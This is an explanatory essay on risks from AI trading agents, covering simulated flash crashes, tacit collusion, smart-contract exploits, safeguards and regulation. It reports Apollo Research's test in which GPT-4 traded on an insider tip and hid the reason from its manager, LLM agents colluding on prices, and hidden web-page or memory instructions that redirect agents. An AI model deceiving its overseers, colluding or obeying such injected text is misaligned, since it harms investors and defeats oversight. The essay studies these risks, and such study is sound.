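Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested how agents react to a single false report. They gave three models a position of 300 shares and an unsourced headline saying that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. When a model sold, it nearly always sold everything.

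They also replayed real hoaxes, including the false report of a White House attack that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the message named Barack Obama, as the original did, but in 96% when it said "the President". It apparently recognized the famous hoax but was no better at judging whether such a report was credible. Luna almost always kept its shares after this message, usually explaining that the report needed confirmation.

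Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in which each agent made a decision every four minutes, trading with the probabilities the researchers had measured. The market was about as deep as a thinly traded stock's. They defined a flash crash as a fall to at least 5% below the share's value within the hour. The fake headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200 and all runs with 300 or more. The price recovered within minutes, but by then many agents had sold their owners' shares far too cheaply.

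Agents could also make a crash worse without any false news. In one test, another trader's large sale lowered the price by 9.2%. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the fall grew to 17.3%, because they tended to sell after their positions had lost money. Luna agents ignored price changes when there was no headline, so they added nothing to the fall.

The number of agents needed for a crash depends heavily on timing and the size of the market. When each agent made decisions on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of headline runs. In a market ten times as deep, it took about 3,000 agents to cause a crash reliably. The trading app Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026, but those agents hold different stocks, and their instructions and models probably vary too.

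### Missing protections in published designs

The same study examined 15 academic designs for trading agents. None described an emergency stop that works without waiting for the language model. No design both recorded a news item's source and required a second source before acting on it. Seven had public code, and none of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

Attackers can exploit such gaps by planting false information where an agent looks for news, hiding instructions in text it reads, or tampering with the notes it keeps between sessions. Two of the code releases also ran model-written programs without a sandbox, so a malicious headline could lead to harmful code running on the owner's computer.

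These findings apply to research prototypes. None of the seven releases could place real orders, and a company that connected one to a brokerage account might add its own limits. The ratings also involved judgement, and a language model applying the same criteria disagreed with the human experts on 53% of them.

### Can trading algorithms collude without communicating?

Trading algorithms can sometimes learn, without exchanging messages, to trade less in a way that raises all their profits. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $112. The price rises by $1 for every 100 shares they buy, and both pay the final price.

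| | A buys | B buys | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 400 | 400 | $108.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Both hold back | 300 | 300 | $106.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| A cheats | 450 | 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

A gains $225 once by cheating. But if B responds by competing for the next two rounds, A earns $1,600 instead of $1,800 in each and loses $400 over the two rounds. The threat of punishment makes it worthwhile to hold back. Other investors lose money because they sell their shares for $106 instead of $108. The price also ends up further from the true value of $112.

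In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that simple learning algorithms can reach such an outcome by themselves. Their traders used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm estimated the long-run profit from every possible order in every situation. It mostly chose the order with the highest estimate, sometimes tried others at random, and updated the estimate for each order it placed.

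When prices clearly reflected how the informed traders had behaved, the algorithms learned to punish overly aggressive trading. After one of them traded too aggressively, the price moved unusually far, and all of them traded aggressively in the next round. In one such market, they earned about 10% more than they would have under competition. The extra profit disappeared when Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the algorithms' inputs, which is good evidence that the algorithms relied on the price to detect overly aggressive trading.

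In markets with a lot of random trading, profits stayed high for a different reason. A large order might be a good choice on average but lose money the first time because of bad luck. The algorithm then underestimates the order's profitability and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. If a strategy starts with good luck instead, the algorithm keeps using it until the estimate is accurate. All the algorithms therefore become too cautious, which raises their joint profits even though none of them punishes the others. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

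Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these algorithms have none. That is a fair point about the word, especially for the overly cautious algorithms. But other investors still bear the cost, and a law against secret agreements might not apply because there is no agreement.

It is less clear whether such algorithms would behave this way in a real market. The algorithms in the study needed between 20 million and about 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. At one round per second during US trading hours, that would take from three and a half to more than 8,000 years. A firm could train its algorithm much faster in a simulator, but it would then learn to deal with simulated competitors rather than real ones. All the traders in the study also used the same algorithm with identical settings.

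A firm might also buy a better algorithm. Dou and colleagues doubt it would, because its competitors would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. But their argument holds only if each firm gives up an immediate advantage for later profits, and a firm that expected its competitors to upgrade anyway would have little reason to delay its own upgrade.

### Do language-model agents collude in the same way?

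Language-model agents can also earn unusually high profits, but usually not because they punish each other for cheating. Tran and Yu (2026) tested this in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by copying a simulated market mid-session. They forced one agent in the copy to cheat for one round, then compared how its competitor behaved in the two versions.

In the trading market, a small model trained against copies of itself earned about 1.15 times the competitive profit, as much as a cartel (a group that shares the profits of a monopoly) would earn. It had learned to do this without colluding, by ordering the number of shares that matched a value in its prompt. Its competitor didn't react to cheating, and the model traded the same way when it was alone. Untrained models varied, and GPT-5.5 traded close to the competitive level.

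Punishment was more common when agents set the price of a product. Models trained against a competitor that kept undercutting them learned to match its price cuts, and in four of nine training runs this made a 10% cut unprofitable. Of nine models given a prompt but no such training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. The trained models were very small by 2026 standards, so larger ones might learn more elaborate strategies.

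High prices alone don't prove that AI agents are colluding. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), markets made up of language models never fully reached the competitive price under any tested condition. A regulator who saw only the prices might mistake poor trading for collusion.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that LLM agents acting as sellers colluded significantly more when they could exchange messages, and less under regulatory oversight. Pressure to earn more made them collude sooner and more strongly. Collusion through messages is closer to ordinary price-fixing than collusion without communication, and investigators could read the messages.

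### Insider tips and flawed smart contracts

An agent can also break the rules without being told to. In a 2023 test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, GPT-4 played a stock trader at an invented company and was under pressure to improve its results. It received a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 traded on the tip, although it knew that management disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager.

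In 2025, Apollo researchers used the same scenario with a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 and found that a simple detector reading the model's internal activity could usually distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones. Both results come from particular models in an invented company, so we can't infer from them how often a trading agent in 2026 would break the law. Newer models may also recognize such a well-known test, as Gemini seems to have recognized the White House hoax.

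Cryptocurrency gives agents a more direct way to take money. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers funds automatically, so anyone who finds a flaw in it may be able to withdraw money that isn't theirs. In 2025, Anthropic tested agents on simulated copies of real blockchains. The agents exploited many contracts that people had already attacked on the real blockchains, and found a few flaws that nobody had reported.

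Anthropic ran these attacks only in simulation, so the attacks took no real money. Exploiting the newly found flaws would have earned barely more than it cost to run the model. But an attacker with a cheaper or better model would make more, and blockchain transfers can't be reversed. Developers can use the same agents to check a contract before they put money into it.

### What has happened in real markets?

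Fake news and automated selling caused serious losses long before language models could trade. In 2000, a fake press release wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes. In 2013, a false report about the White House briefly erased $136 billion from the stock market. Trading algorithms that reacted in similar ways to one another contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour.

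These events show that the basic mechanism is real, but not that language-model agents would be more dangerous than the algorithms involved at the time. An agent that asks for a second source, as Luna sometimes did, might even make such a crash less likely. The known real-money losses from these agents, such as those of the memecoin accounts, fell mainly on the agents' owners.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes how British financial firms use agents, based on an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% reported using agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% reported agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. The Bank thinks the most important parts of the financial system have made only limited use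 of agents so far.

### Order limits, trading halts and liability

Order limits block trades that are too large or too risky, trading halts stop trading after a sharp price move, and liability makes someone pay for the harm. They cover different risks:

| Risk | Order limits | Trading halts | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty agent places huge orders | Yes | Only if the price moves sharply | Yes, if investigators can identify the owner |
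| Many agents sell on the same false news | Partly, because each order may be small | Yes, if the halt comes early enough | Weakly, because no single agent caused the fall |
| Algorithms hold back without an agreement | No | No | Unclear, because they may have broken no law |
| An agent trades on inside information | No | No | Yes, if someone discovers it |
| An agent exploits a flawed smart contract | Only if the contract has its own limits | Rarely | Yes, if investigators can trace the attacker |

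Regulators already require order limits in much of conventional trading. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before sending them and to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders. These checks, like an invoice agent's payment limits, work best when they run outside the model.

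The main US trading halt for individual stocks sets a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Wang and Saxena added this rule to their market with a 5% band. Trading never paused in 300 runs with the fake headline, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and pulled the average down along with the price.

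They also tested protections built into the agents' own trading systems. The table gives the average largest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Protection | Fake headline | Large sale by another trader | Crash like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without protection | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange trading halt | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
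| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

The automatic freeze worked best overall. It stopped the agents from placing orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within 60 seconds, without waiting for the model. But it sometimes stopped agents in a calm market too, on average 2.4 times an hour with 400 Gemini agents. Requiring a second source entirely prevented the crash caused by the false headline, but it didn't help when the agents were reacting to prices. It would also fail if another news outlet repeated the false story.

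The effect of a loss limit depends on what it makes the agent do. The limits in the table stopped the agent from trading. When Wang and Saxena instead used a stop-loss, which sells the shares after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 tests, because each sale pushed the price lower and triggered more sales. A rule that protects one investor can therefore crash the price if hundreds of agents follow it in the same stock.

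### How regulators' views changed

The Bank of England became more concerned about AI in financial markets. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told British lawmakers that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026, Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reported that the Bank was planning tests of herding, in which agents all sell together and deepen a fall in prices.

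Bank of England Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden went further in June, saying that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that requiring a person to oversee every action was unlikely to be realistic, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that the Bank was considering market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. The Bank is working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks, to simulate how agents behave together.

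In November, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten liquidity, the ease with which investors can buy or sell without moving the price much (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Financial Policy Committee gave a similar warning that month, adding that agents could cause trouble together even if each one did what its owner intended. It wants safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority. These warnings don't contradict Hall's 2025 view, because they concern what could happen as agents become more common.

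The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has published 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, including management oversight, testing and plans for handling incidents. Such practices can make each firm's agents safer, but a firm that tests only its own agents can't find out how they would interact with everyone else's. Testing those interactions requires a regulator, or a shared simulation such as the Bank's.

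The SEC's position is less settled. Its former chair Gary Gensler warned about cooperation between trading machines. The agency proposed new rules on AI in 2023 but withdrew them in 2025. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the current chair, Paul Atkins, 13 questions about AI trading agents, including whether they might all make the same trades. General rules such as the order limits still apply.

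### Who pays when an agent causes a loss?

Hall argued in 2024 that the manager who chooses a trading algorithm is responsible for what it does. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he said that a manager who picks a complex system over a simpler one must also answer for any harm caused by the difference. This was his personal view, but it gives a clear rule for professional trading firms, which have a manager who made the choice and money to pay for the damage.

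The rule is harder to apply when a customer lets an agent manage their savings. Suppose the customer tells the agent to invest cautiously, but a hidden message on a web page makes it put everything into a worthless cryptocurrency. The customer chose the agent, its developer failed to block the message, and the broker accepted the order, so each might reasonably blame the others.

Business Quarter reports that the Bank's committee considers liability and compensation in such cases unresolved. Some financial institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. Those that allow access will need to know which system placed an order, whom it represented and what that person had authorized. A secure record of the customer's instructions would provide this information and could show that the agent had exceeded its authority. But lawmakers or courts would still have to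 decide whether the customer, the developer or the broker should bear the loss.
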